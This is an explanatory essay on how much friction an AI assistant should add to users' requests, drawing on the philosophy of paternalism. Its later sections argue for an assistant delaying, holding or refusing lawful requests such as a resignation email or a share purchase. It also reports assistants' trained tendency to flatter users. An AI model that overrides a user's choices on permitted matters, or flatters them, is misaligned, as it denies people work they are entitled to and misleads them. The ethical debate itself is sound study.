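# When an AI Assistant Should Challenge, Slow or Redirect Its User

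## What friction is and why the question arises

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Newer assistants can also send emails, edit code and place orders. Most requests call only for competent work. Others are harder because the person asking may later regret the result, or wants comfort when disagreement would do them more good. In these cases, the assistant can do what the person asks, or it can challenge, slow or redirect them.

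Friction is anything an assistant does that makes a person stop, think or work before getting what they asked for. It ranges from a one-line caution to a refusal. The question of how much friction an assistant should apply is a new form of an old question about paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good.

Four requests show how varied the problem is. Someone dictates a furious resignation email at midnight, after an argument with their manager, and tells the assistant, "send it." A programmer writes, "fix the bug this way," but the assistant's analysis of the code points to a better fix. Someone else writes, "just tell me I was right to cut off my sister." A saver who has decided to put everything into one company's shares adds, "no warnings, please."

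The email is written in anger and can't be recalled once sent. The programmer chose the bug fix calmly, can undo it next week, and may know things about the code that the assistant does not. The person writing about the sister is asking for approval rather than action, on a matter of values where the assistant has heard only one side. The share purchase is lawful and the money belongs to the buyer, but the loss could be ruinous, and the buyer has given an instruction about friction.

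People do bring such requests to assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it had distorted a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found about fifty cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many of the senders soon regretted it. Others asked Claude to judge people in their lives and rarely questioned its answers. People visibly acted against their own values by following Claude's script in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell Claude. Many requests also carry real stakes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort some 250,000 Claude conversations by what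 could go wrong. Of those it could assess, 56% involved work that affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could have serious consequences.

### Six levels of friction

The level of friction is the strength of the resistance. The midnight email can illustrate all six.

| Level | What the assistant does with the resignation email |
|---|---|
| Comply | Sends it |
| Comply with a remark | Sends it, and mentions that a calmer note in the morning could still soften the tone |
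| Ask first | Asks whether the email should really go out tonight |
| Argue against | Gives reasons for waiting, such as the reference the person may need, and sends it if they insist |
| Delay or do part | Polishes the text but leaves it as a draft, or schedules it for eight in the morning |
| Decline | Refuses to send it |

The assistant withholds something only at the last two levels. At the lower levels, a person who repeats the request gets the email sent, but loses some time and may be irritated.

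The timing of friction matters as well as its strength. A remark that arrives with the finished bug fix can still help, because the programmer can reverse the change, but a remark that arrives after the email has been sent is too late. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists sending an email and deleting a file among the actions that may be impossible to reverse, and requires extra care with them. When a chatbot only drafts text, the person has a chance to reconsider before pressing "send". An assistant with access to the mailbox can send the email itself, so the person gets that chance only if the assistant pauses first.

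### Stated wishes and considered wishes

The case for friction rests on a gap between a user's stated wish and their considered wish. The stated wish is what the user has said they want, including any wish about friction, such as "no warnings". The considered wish is what they would want after getting the relevant information and thinking calmly.

The words "the same person" matter in that definition because the test is what the user would choose, not what a prudent stranger would. If a saver understands how often single companies fail, has thought about it for a month and still wants the shares, then buying them is a considered wish, however unwise the purchase looks.

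A person's considered wish can also differ from what is good for them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should act as fiduciaries, a legal term for people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first. The paper considers the objection that such an agent would refuse a user who asks for the best vape, because vaping is unhealthy. It replies that a fiduciary should advise the person and leave their autonomy intact. The two ideas need separate names because an adult who knows the risks may, on reflection, still want to vape. Refusing would then serve the person's health but defeat their considered wish.

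OpenAI now draws much the same distinction. In October 2026 it replaced the earlier Model Spec with a version built on five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that uses an angry email as its example. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and may raise these points. It must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The assistant therefore may not quietly fail to send the email, but the passage leaves open how hard it may press the user before sending.

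In practice, nobody can observe a user's considered wish at the moment of the request. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with what they call authentic values. They mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom reveals what the person deeply cares about.

### Misses and false alarms

An assistant that cannot see a person's considered wish will make two kinds of error. A miss is complying when friction would have served that wish. If the angry employee wakes up appalled, sending the email was a miss. A false alarm is adding friction to a wish the person had already thought through. Suggesting that the employee sleep on it was a false alarm if they had planned for months to leave, had another job waiting and merely finished writing late.

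Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the assistant has to work from imperfect signs such as the hour, the tone and the sum of money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask an assistant to send an angry resignation email, and 100 of them would regret it. An assistant that asks first only when the email contains insults might miss 60 of those 100 and bother 45 of the other 900. One that asks whenever the hour is late might miss only 10 but bother 360. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence about the person.

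The right setting depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the chance that the person would not stand by the request, *M* the harm of a miss, *q* the chance that friction prevents that harm, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Friction is then worth adding, roughly, when

*p* × *q* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose a regretted resignation is 100 times as bad as a needless question, and a question prevents half of the regretted ones. Asking is then worthwhile once the chance of regret passes about 2%. A refusal might prevent 80% of regretted resignations but burden the settled employee twenty times as much as a question does, so it is worthwhile only above 20%. Mild friction therefore needs much weaker evidence than strong friction. The formula does not determine how to set *M* and *F*, however, and on some moral views the weighing itself is mistaken, because interfering with a competent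 adult is a wrong that a good outcome cannot make up for.

### Two neighbouring questions

Assistants also refuse some requests because they could harm other people, and the user's considered wish does not decide those cases. Someone who has thought calmly about committing a burglary still gets no help. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a sample specification that makes this distinction: the assistant should make overlooked risks clear and then respect the user's choice, but this respect does not extend to helping with genuinely harmful conduct. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, OpenAI's 2025 document puts instructions for self-harm and help with violence in one category of harmful instructions. The sister is also affected in the third case, but an assistant that hesitates to endorse the break usually does so for the sake of the user, who may miss her.

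Correcting a factual error is also different from adding friction. If the saver believes that the government insures the shares against loss, the assistant should correct the mistake, even if the saver has asked for "no warnings". The same applies if a programmer's fix calls a function that does not exist. The question of friction arises once the facts are clear, when the saver knows the risk and wants to go ahead, or when the fix will work but will make the code harder to maintain.

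### Why assistants comply, and why designers began to slow things down

Assistants tend to comply, so they are prone to fail to push back when they should. Developers commonly train them on the answers that people prefer, which can reward sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. In Claude's user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a marked potential for distortion received more approval than the baseline. They leave open whether the ratings were short-sighted or users really wanted to defer. Companies may also have little commercial reason to build in dissent, because users like assistants that are polite and seem like-minded, as Joshi (2024) observed in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*

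Interface designers favoured ease long before chatbots. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the standard advice to "make it easy" and some of its successes, such as a pension scheme that enrols workers automatically and lets them opt out. They also describe cases where ease went wrong, such as Amazon's One-Click button, which removes the pause in which a shopper might reconsider. People in a "hot" state of temptation do things they would reject in a "cold" one, and a waiting period gives them time to calm down.

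Positive friction is the designers' name for obstacles that benefit the person they slow down. Chen and Schmidt distinguish four purposes:

- strengthening self-control, as a waiting period does;
- interrupting habit, as when a dialog box prompts reflection before a program closes;
- prompting action, as when someone signs a contract committing them to a goal;
- giving up speed for some other good, as in a slow supermarket lane where shoppers can talk.

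The midnight email looks like a case for self-control, while the bug fix and the sister look more like cases for questioning an assumption. The email fits less well than it first appears, because self-control designs suit people who already have a clear goal and want help keeping to it, and the angry employee has not asked for such help. Chen and Schmidt offer a way of classifying friction but do not test whether it works.

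In *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025), İnan, Sicilia and colleagues applied the idea to conversation. They define positive friction as intentional moves that slow an interaction for a good long-term effect, and they accept that users may find these moves intrusive. They list five moves: revealing an assumption, pausing, restating, giving more detail than the person requested, and probing with a question. They had engineering students label such moves in existing dialogues and write new ones, which were mostly questions. The students' agreement on labels reached at best 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so recognising friction is partly a matter of taste. The dialogues concerned travel bookings and household chores, where friction helps the system find out what the user wants. Unlike a booking, which can be checked against the user's requirements, the cases of the sister and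 the savings have no clear right answer.

More friction is not always better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on coloured highlights that marked uncertain or contested claims. Readers skimmed when there was too little friction and were needlessly burdened when there was too much. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots, one of which replied only with questions. The same constraint helped or obstructed people depending on their goals and ways of working, a small example of the problem of misses and false alarms.

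Some researchers use "friction" differently, to mean misunderstanding and breakdown between user and model. Shao and colleagues count anything that impedes or slows a user's progress, including vague requests and invented facts, and find it in 49.7% of conversations. That figure does not measure how often Claude challenged anyone. Their data does include some deliberate friction in the form of refusals, which some users answered by expressing urgency, appealing to emotion or claiming authority.

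### Five positions

There are five broad answers to the question, and an assistant could combine them. On the most permissive, the assistant tells the user what they may have overlooked and then complies, so it would write one sentence about the email's tone and then send it. A more protective view allows the assistant to step in when something has impaired the choice or the loss would be grave. Under the milder form of this view, soft paternalism, the assistant interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, so it could hold the email until morning. Under hard paternalism, it also interferes with informed and voluntary choices that are bad for the user, so it could resist the share purchase even when the saver is calm and well informed.

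Another approach is choice architecture, the way options are presented, ordered and preset. The assistant might offer "send at 8 a.m." as the default, with "send now" beside it. A fourth is motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change and avoids arguing for it. An assistant using it would ask what the employee hopes will happen once the manager has read the email.

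The remaining position is to let users decide in advance. Joshi argued in 2024 that users themselves should decide how far an assistant challenges their beliefs. Someone could choose, while calm, how much the assistant should resist them late at night. It is less clear whether the saver's "no warnings, please" is this kind of choice, because the saver makes the request along with the purchase, and both may come from the same excitement.

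## First position: inform the user, then comply

The most permissive view is that an assistant owes an adult user the relevant facts and then the help they asked for. It may mention that a single company can fail, or that a better bug fix exists. If the user still wants to go ahead, the assistant may not withhold help for the user's own good. When only the user stands to lose, this position rules out delaying and declining, the two strongest levels of friction. People who hold it disagree about how much the assistant may question the user or argue before helping.

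### Mill's argument

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence in *On Liberty* (1859), writing about law and the pressure of public opinion. He held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant".

Part of Mill's case is that people have a greater interest in their own welfare than almost anyone else has, and that even the most ordinary person knows immeasurably more about their own feelings and circumstances than an outsider can. The outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong about this person. For example, an assistant reading an angry resignation email may rightly presume that people who resign in anger often regret it, but not know that this user has another job offer. This argument weakens as assistants gain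 access to mailboxes and long histories, although even a full mailbox doesn't show how much the job matters to the user.

Mill also thought that choosing has value in itself. He believed that judgement, like muscle, improves only with use. Someone who lets the world choose their plan of life, he wrote, needs only an "ape-like" faculty of imitation. He granted that others might guide such a person well and keep them from harm, but asked what that person would then be worth as a human being. Unlike the point about knowledge, this one would apply even if the adviser were always right.

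Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". People can judge fairly well how someone's behaviour affects them, but when they judge what is good for someone else, they mostly go by their own tastes. One of his examples was the Puritans, who put down music and dancing wherever they had the power. The same worry applies to assistants, because what they treat as a reckless purchase may partly reflect what the people who rated their answers in training would be afraid to buy.

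Mill still thought that other people may offer someone advice, and even force it on them, so long as that person remains "the final judge". He also wished that politeness allowed more frank criticism. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that someone who risks only themselves, for example by crossing an unsafe bridge, should be "only warned of the danger". He made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone in a state of excitement "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". He also thought the law may require a warning label on poison, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. An assistant that followed Mill could argue hard against the share purchase, provided it then placed the order.

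### Whose decision it is

Mill's argument doesn't directly yield a rule for assistants, for two reasons. First, his points about knowledge and error are about probabilities, so they don't apply when an outsider does know better. For this sort of reason, Gerald Dworkin doubts in *Paternalism* that weighing benefits can support a ban on paternalism as nearly absolute as Mill's. He also finds a separate argument in Mill, based on the value of free choice itself. Second, Mill argued against compulsion, and an assistant that declines to send an email doesn't compel the employee, who can still send it without the assistant.

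In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a competent adult to a sovereign state. A state keeps its authority over its territory even if it governs badly or its neighbours would govern better. In the same way, a person has a right to make decisions about their own life, and that right does not shrink as the chance of a mistake grows. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Groll counts Feinberg among those who deny that this authority ultimately rests on the good it does.

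Groll then asks what it takes to defer to such authority, and compares two patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs an operation to fit a feeding tube. He understands the risks and benefits, and refuses. Carl needs the same operation and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been competent to decide. Suppose neither man has the operation, in each case because he refused. The person deciding for Carl has weighed his refusal alongside everything else that affects his good, such as the trauma of forced surgery, and concluded that it settles the matter. In Groll's terms, Carl's will is *substantially decisive*. Bob's refusal is more like an order from the only person entitled to give it. It excludes the doctor's opinion of Bob's good from the decision, so Bob's will is *structurally decisive*.

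Suppose Bob's doctor treats him as if he were Carl. She weighs everything up and tells him she has decided against surgery because he is unwilling. Bob gets what he wanted but can still complain, because the decision was not hers to make. Groll defines paternalism to cover such cases: A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for B's good without treating B's will as structurally decisive.

On this definition, an assistant can comply for the wrong reason. If it multiplies the chance of regret by the harm and sends the email because the result favours sending, the employee is in Bob's position. OpenAI's 2026 rule against treating a predicted decision as one the user has made supports a similar conclusion. The definition also covers acts the person never hears about. Groll describes Sabina, who secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has no wish on the matter because it has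 never occurred to him that anyone would do this. An assistant that quietly removed the insults from an email before sending it would be treating the email's author as Sabina treats Ernest.

Groll's discussion also helps with the gap about compulsion. Bob may refuse surgery, but he can't necessarily demand it, since the doctor may have reasons of her own for not operating. If he has authority over his own good, though, he can demand that she not refuse *simply* for his good. Another of Groll's characters, Eleanor, bans trans fats from her company's canteen against the unanimous wishes of her staff. Groll thinks she acts wrongly if her only motive is their health, but not if she wants to cut the firm's health-care costs. By the same reasoning, if a brokerage set up its assistant to turn away very large single-share orders, a saver could call that paternalism if the aim was to protect the saver,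 but not if it was to limit the firm's legal exposure. This distinction depends heavily on motives, which a company can easily relabel, and the saver ends up without the shares either way.

Groll himself suggests instead that paternalism is impermissible when it rests partly on a belief that someone capable of sound judgement will fail to use it. He admits that it is still hard to explain why interfering should be wrong when that belief is justified. An assistant could often be justified in thinking that a furious employee is about to make a mistake.

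### The insulting judgement

Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin in a 2000 article, had already shifted attention from lost liberty to the attitude behind the act. On Shiffrin's definition, A acts paternalistically towards B when A substitutes A's judgement or action for B's, in a matter that is B's to control, on the grounds that A's is better. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019), which examines Shiffrin's article in detail, illustrates the appeal of this approach with two brothers. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and Malcolm, who expects him to fail, buys every carton of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops each morning. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may even help him get what he most wants, but he treats Angus like a child. An assistant that declines to send an email can be paternalistic in the same way, even though the user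 can still send it.

Jonathan Quong defines paternalism more narrowly in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). The paternalist must be trying to improve another person's life and acting on a negative judgement of that person's ability to handle the decision, even with the relevant information. For Quong, this is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as having a lower status, like someone who can't rationally pursue their own good. Since the definition assumes the person is already informed, this position allows an assistant to inform people. Telling the programmer about a bug in a software library implies only that they hadn't heard of it, whereas refusing to write their fix once they know implies that they can't be trusted with the decision.

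Fox doubts that paternalism is especially insulting. A burglar also treats the householder as someone who doesn't count, and a paternalist at least cares about the person, which softens the insult. Fox also draws on David Enoch, who argues that nobody has a moral right to be well thought of. If the low opinion is accurate, whatever is wrong must lie in acting on it. The insult therefore better explains why friction is hurtful than why it is wrong. Fox rests most of the case against paternalism on its intrusion into decisions that belong to someone else, which is close to Feinberg's idea of sovereignty.

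### When a warning is disrespectful

If a low opinion of someone's judgement can make an action insulting, it can also make advice insulting. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving a person reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a matter that is theirs. Tsai is concerned with distrust of someone's capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. This argument challenges Mill's ready acceptance of unsolicited advice.

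Telling the saver "The company's auditor resigned on Tuesday" supplies a fact that they may well have missed. Asking "Have you considered that shares can go down?" assumes that someone about to move all their savings has overlooked the most obvious risk of shares. Repeating a warning can have the same effect. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) describes Fatima, whose doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs at concerts. She has ignored their advice so far and is keen to go to another concert tonight. Another warning would tell her nothing new, so it could only pressure her or suggest that she had not understood.

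*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that reasoning with someone can be disrespectful, but holds that the wrong lies in doing it against their will. If a user has said "no warnings, please", even a tactful warning wrongs them on this account, whereas Tsai's might allow a remark that shows no distrust. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, places more value on persuasion, and treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising that they are rational. If so, an assistant that kept quiet about the sister's side of the story because the user seemed too fragile to hear it would also be showing distrust.

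A workable standard is for the assistant to volunteer what the user probably doesn't know and would want to know, state it as a fact about the world rather than about the user's state of mind, and say it only once. It will sometimes tell users what they already know, but a short factual remark does less harm than most false alarms.

### Can a machine's remark insult?

On Quong's account, someone has to hold the low opinion. It is unclear whether an assistant can hold opinions of its users in this sense, though the people who write its instructions certainly can. Nicolas Cornell, another theorist whom Fox discusses, requires no such motive. Cornell imagines a park ranger who puts up a sign forbidding people to climb certain rocks, in order to protect rare lichens. Climbers may reasonably take the sign to mean that the authorities know better than they do, and for Cornell that is enough to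 make it paternalistic. An assistant's remark could then be paternalistic whether or not the assistant has opinions or motives. Fox objects that this stretches the idea to cover any act that an uninformed observer could reasonably misread. But Fox's own view does little to excuse an assistant, because it holds that real concern for the person softens the insult, and it is doubtful that an assistant has any.

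The form of the warning may matter more than its source. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) compares paternalism by the state with paternalism between individuals, and argues that general rules have an advantage because they are less likely to stigmatise anyone. A trading app can show the same notice to every customer above a certain sum without singling anyone out, as "You sound upset tonight" would. But a uniform notice also goes to people who need no warning, and it can't mention the one fact that a particular customer has missed. Unlike a printed label, an assistant can respond to the individual, but this also makes its remarks feel like judgements.

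Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that several features of online settings are especially conducive to wrongful rational persuasion. An assistant's remark can therefore be accurate and well reasoned without being respectful.

### Compliance is an influence too

Critics reply that an assistant has no neutral option. Drafting a polished resignation letter in ten seconds makes it easier to resign, and warmly telling a user "you were right" may make it harder for them to ring the sister. Claude had drafted or coached the regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues found, so its help was part of what went wrong. The user's wish may also be a passing impulse, in which case the assistant puts what they want at midnight ahead of what they will want in the morning.

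In *Respect for what?*, Kalle Grill notes that someone may choose one thing while preferring another, and might prefer a third if their false beliefs were corrected. Grill concludes that respecting a person's will means respecting both their choices and their preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. A person's considered wish therefore carries some weight when it conflicts with what they say they want.

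Defenders can admit that compliance influences people and still distinguish between kinds of influence. Users can doubt, weigh or ignore information and then decide for themselves, whereas a refusal takes effect whatever they conclude. Information also deals directly with the false beliefs Grill discusses, without anyone having to guess what the user would want if they knew better. Mill called strong impulses "another name for energy" and counted them as part of a person's character. What someone wants in the morning is not automatically what they really want, since a person who has put up with a bullying manager for years may find the nerve to leave only at midnight.

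This reply works better for influence than for impulse. Information helps people who are in a state to use it, and Mill concedes, by making an exception for excitement, that some are not. If "full use" of reflection means what it seems to, the exception covers a great deal of late-night anger, and his rule no longer protects the angry employee from being overridden. Anyone who wants the rule to protect the employee has to limit the exception to people who can barely reason, and accept that others will send emails they regret. In the terms used earlier, holding this position means accepting more misses in order to avoid overriding people who meant what they said.

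### The four requests

Before sending the midnight email, a follower of Mill would warn in one sentence that its tone may lose the employee a reference, and wait for the employee to confirm. Someone persuaded by Tsai might leave out the warning, since the employee knows how angry the email is. Both would mention something the employee had probably missed, such as a client copied on the email or a bonus due on Friday. Neither would save the email as a draft against the employee's wishes.

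The bug fix is the easiest case. The assistant writes the fix the programmer asked for and explains in a line or two why another might be better. It comments on the code, not the programmer's competence. If it substituted the other fix without saying so, it would repeat Sabina's mistake.

"Just tell me I was right to cut off my sister" is a harder request, because complying means making a claim. Groll points out that authority over what to do differs from authority over what is true. A demand can give someone a reason to act even if they expect no good to come of it, but it can't give them a reason to believe a statement they know to be false. So the user can decide whether to see their sister, and can have the assistant write the letter that ends contact, but can't make the verdict true by demanding it. An honest assistant can say that the choice was the user's to make, that the treatment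 they describe would drive many people away, and that it has heard only one side. It then does not press for a reconciliation.

The saver has asked for no warnings, but Mill's argument for labelling poison suggests stating the danger plainly once anyway, since nobody wants to be ignorant of it. That argument fails if the saver already knows the danger, and people often ask for silence because they have heard the warnings before. The assistant should therefore mention a material fact once if the saver seems to lack it, and otherwise say nothing. Then it places the order, even though the loss could be ruinous. Mill openly accepted such losses. He wrote that the mistakes people make against advice are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain" them, but he offered no measure of either harm.

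## Second position: step in when the choice is impaired or the loss is grave

A more protective view starts from Mill's exception for people too excited to reflect. Soft paternalists respect a competent adult's choice, but they would interfere to find out whether a message typed at midnight expresses one. Hard paternalists would sometimes also stop someone who has clearly thought the decision through. Both might hold the resignation email overnight, but the soft paternalist would have no further objection if the employee still wanted to resign in the morning.

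### The unsafe bridge

Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe, with no time for a warning. He argued that the officer may seize the traveller and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the traveller "does not desire to fall into the river". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, the traveller speaks only Japanese, so the officer can't explain the danger.

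In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg points out that the officer is guessing, since the traveller may want to jump or have some reason to risk the crossing. Feinberg thinks the seizure is justified anyway, because most people have no such wish. If the traveller still wants to go on after hearing the warning, the officer must let go.

A chatbot is seldom in the officer's position, because it can nearly always warn the user. The user's ignorance alone therefore justifies a warning but not withholding anything. An assistant that works while its user is away is closer to the officer's position. Suppose a saver tells it in the evening to buy one company's shares when the market opens, and at seven the next morning, while the saver is asleep, the company admits that its accounts were false. Buying the shares would follow the instruction but probably defeat its purpose, so the assistant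 may hold the order until it can reach the saver.

### What makes a choice less than voluntary

Feinberg extended the idea from ignorance to other defects. A person takes a risk in a fully voluntary way when they know all the relevant facts and nobody and nothing is compelling them. Most choices fall somewhat short of that. The main defects can all turn up in requests to an assistant:

- *Ignorance.* A tenant gives notice without knowing that the lease charges a penalty for leaving early.
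- *Pressure.* A caller posing as the bank's fraud team is telling the user to move money while the user types.
- *Intoxication.* Someone who has been drinking wants to message a former partner.
- *Disturbance.* Rage, panic or severe depression is shaping the request.
- *Immaturity.* A fourteen-year-old wants a letter withdrawing from school.

Impairment alone does not justify interference. Feinberg would let a drunk person walk home along a safe road, because even choices that are far from voluntary deserve protection unless there is good reason to think they are dangerous. Soft paternalism therefore gives an assistant no reason to delay a drunk user's pizza order.

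An unwise choice can still be voluntary. Feinberg illustrates this with a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, the doctor may refuse, because the patient is not choosing the harm. If the patient says they want the drug because it is harmful, the request is so odd that the doctor may presume some disturbance until evidence shows otherwise. But if the patient says the pleasure is worth the risk, and the risk is similar to that of smoking, Feinberg thinks this is a choice many normal people make voluntarily, even if it is unreasonable. In his view, the state may keep confronting smokers with the medical facts and even make smoking more expensive, but may not forbid it. Feinberg is therefore more tolerant of repeated warnings than Tsai is, though he was thinking of public campaigns, not remarks to one person.

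Later regret doesn't show that a choice was involuntary either. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. Feinberg's principles rule out interfering with their choice, because voluntariness depends on the quality of the decision when they make it. Similarly, a soft paternalist should not have stopped an employee who resigned after careful thought to join another firm, then regretted it when that firm collapsed a year later.

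### Why a hold is easier to justify than a veto

Feinberg's most extreme example is a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A police officer may use force at once to stop him, on the presumption that he is not in his right mind, since hardly anyone who was would choose to do this. But the man must then have the chance to rebut that presumption before a tribunal. The stranger the act, the stronger the evidence the tribunal should require. Its task is "to determine whether the choice really is his", not to judge whether the choice is wise.

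A temporary hold therefore needs only a serious doubt about whether the person means the request, and the hold itself helps to settle that doubt. If the employee wakes up and still wants to resign, the assistant sends the email, and the false alarm has delayed it by eight hours. A lasting veto requires the stronger claim that the person should not get what they want even if they do mean it. People might also agree to holds in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the argument that, because we know we can become depressed, we would all accept short interventions against suicide while someone finds out whether we are ill.

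This argument has limits. Some delays amount to vetoes, as when a job offer expires at midnight and the assistant holds the acceptance until eight the next morning. A hold also works as a check only when the impairment will pass. Anger may fade overnight, but a fourteen-year-old's immaturity won't, so the decision has to go to a parent or the school. Feinberg's man with the axe gets a hearing, whereas a user whose assistant keeps asking "are you sure?" has nobody to appeal to. An assistant that holds something should at least tell the user, say when the hold will end and explain what would end it sooner.

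Whether the user is calm is a poor test of whether the assistant should go ahead. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, a paper on medical decisions, points out that even spontaneous choices triggered by emotion usually have reasons behind them. It matters more whether people can notice when an emotional response conflicts with their own priorities, and adjust. An employee who is furious but answers "yes, I know about the reference, and I have another offer" has shown that ability. The evidence on whether an assistant can reliably recognise such signs is mixed and needs separate treatment.

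### The sliding scale of capacity

Doctors have long needed a practical version of this test for patients who refuse treatment. Someone must judge whether the patient has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to make that particular decision. Most theorists look for four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. These abilities come in degrees, but the judgment has to be yes or no because somebody must have the final say.

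James Drane proposed in 1984 that the standard for a patient's capacity should depend on what is at stake, and Buchanan and Brock (1986) defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others*. On this sliding scale, a patient choosing between two equally good antibiotics needs to show little capacity, while one who refuses life-saving treatment needs to show a lot. An English court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Feinberg later adopted a similar standard for voluntariness in *Harm to Self*. As Arneson explains, a choice only has to be "voluntary enough", and the amount required rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm.

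The scale has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, a riskier choice requires more *ability*. In the second, the ability required stays the same, but a riskier choice requires more *evidence* that the person has it. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the question. Of these, 22 supported the first version, including Drane's and Buchanan and Brock's, 12 supported only the second, and 7 supported neither.

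The second version follows from how bad each kind of error is. Under the earlier formula, about a 2% chance of regret justifies a question when a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the chance has to reach about 17%, so the assistant can go ahead with the request on weaker evidence that the user means it, even if the user's state of mind is the same in both cases.

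Critics object that the scale lets doctors reject choices they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry says doctors once often assumed that a patient who refused beneficial treatment was incapable of deciding. A sliding scale can bring that assumption back, because the doctor also judges how bad the outcome would be. It can even imply that a patient is competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Yet an ability doesn't normally change with the stakes. A cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is just as skilled when competing for a place at chef school as when making breakfast.

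Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, describe a severely depressed man who understands his situation, refuses food and treatment, and wants to die. If his mood lifts slightly and he consents, nobody will question his competence, although he has learned nothing new and reasons no better than before. If his mood then dips and he refuses again, his doctors will overrule him. Culver and Gert conclude that the doctors object to his decision, not his ability to make it. They think the doctors are right to intervene, but should say openly that they are overriding a competent person whose refusal is seriously irrational. They would override only refusals that lead to death or serious permanent injury and benefit nobody.

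In clinical practice, judgements about whether a choice is impaired are closely tied to judgements about how grave the loss would be. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing problem. An assessor first found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A therapist then established that certain foods carried a smaller choking risk than her carers had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

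Defenders reply that capacity was never purely a measure of ability. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* treats it as a way of distributing the authority to decide, in which case risk may properly affect it. The version based on evidence is even easier to defend, and Berens and Kim found no critic of the scale who attacked it. It also suggests a check on an assistant, which is to ask whether it would pause if someone equally angry, at the same hour, asked it to send a grovelling apology. If it would pause only for the resignation, either the resignation is harder to undo or the assistant disapproves of resigning. If the resignation is harder to undo, that is a good reason to pause, and the assistant should say "you can't take this back" rather than "you're too upset to decide".

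### The case for overriding a voluntary choice

Arneson thinks soft paternalists put too much weight on whether a choice is voluntary. A lucky person can live very well without ever deciding carefully, while an unlucky person can make careful, voluntary choices that all end in disaster. If what ultimately matters is how people's lives go, an outsider should sometimes prevent the disaster. A right against interference might still count for a lot, but Arneson calls it fanaticism to uphold that right when the interference is slight and the person stands to lose an enormous amount.

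Arneson adds an argument about fairness. Through no fault of their own, some people are worse at making decisions than others, and on average their lives go worse. Rules that forbid bad options mainly help these people, while freedom from such rules mainly benefits people who would have chosen well anyway. Opposition to paternalism therefore looks to Arneson like "an ideology of the good choosers". Applied to assistants, the argument supports asking a question that wastes a few seconds of a confident investor's time, because a bad chooser who is never asked may lose a pension.

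The American philosopher Sarah Conly gives the best-known recent defence of hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She draws on research showing that people commonly and predictably discount the future, overrate their own chances and misjudge risks, so they often choose means that defeat their own ends. Giving them information does little to help, since most smokers already know what smoking does. A ban on cigarettes, she argues, would help smokers get the long and healthy life that most of them want. Conly doesn't think this is disrespectful, because in her view respecting people means treating them as they are, not pretending that they reason better than they do.

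Conly sets four conditions on coercion. The activity must really conflict with the person's own long-term ends; Conly doesn't propose to tell people what to want. The measure must work. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the distress and resentment it causes. And it must be the most efficient way of preventing the activity, so a ban isn't justified if a milder measure would work as well.

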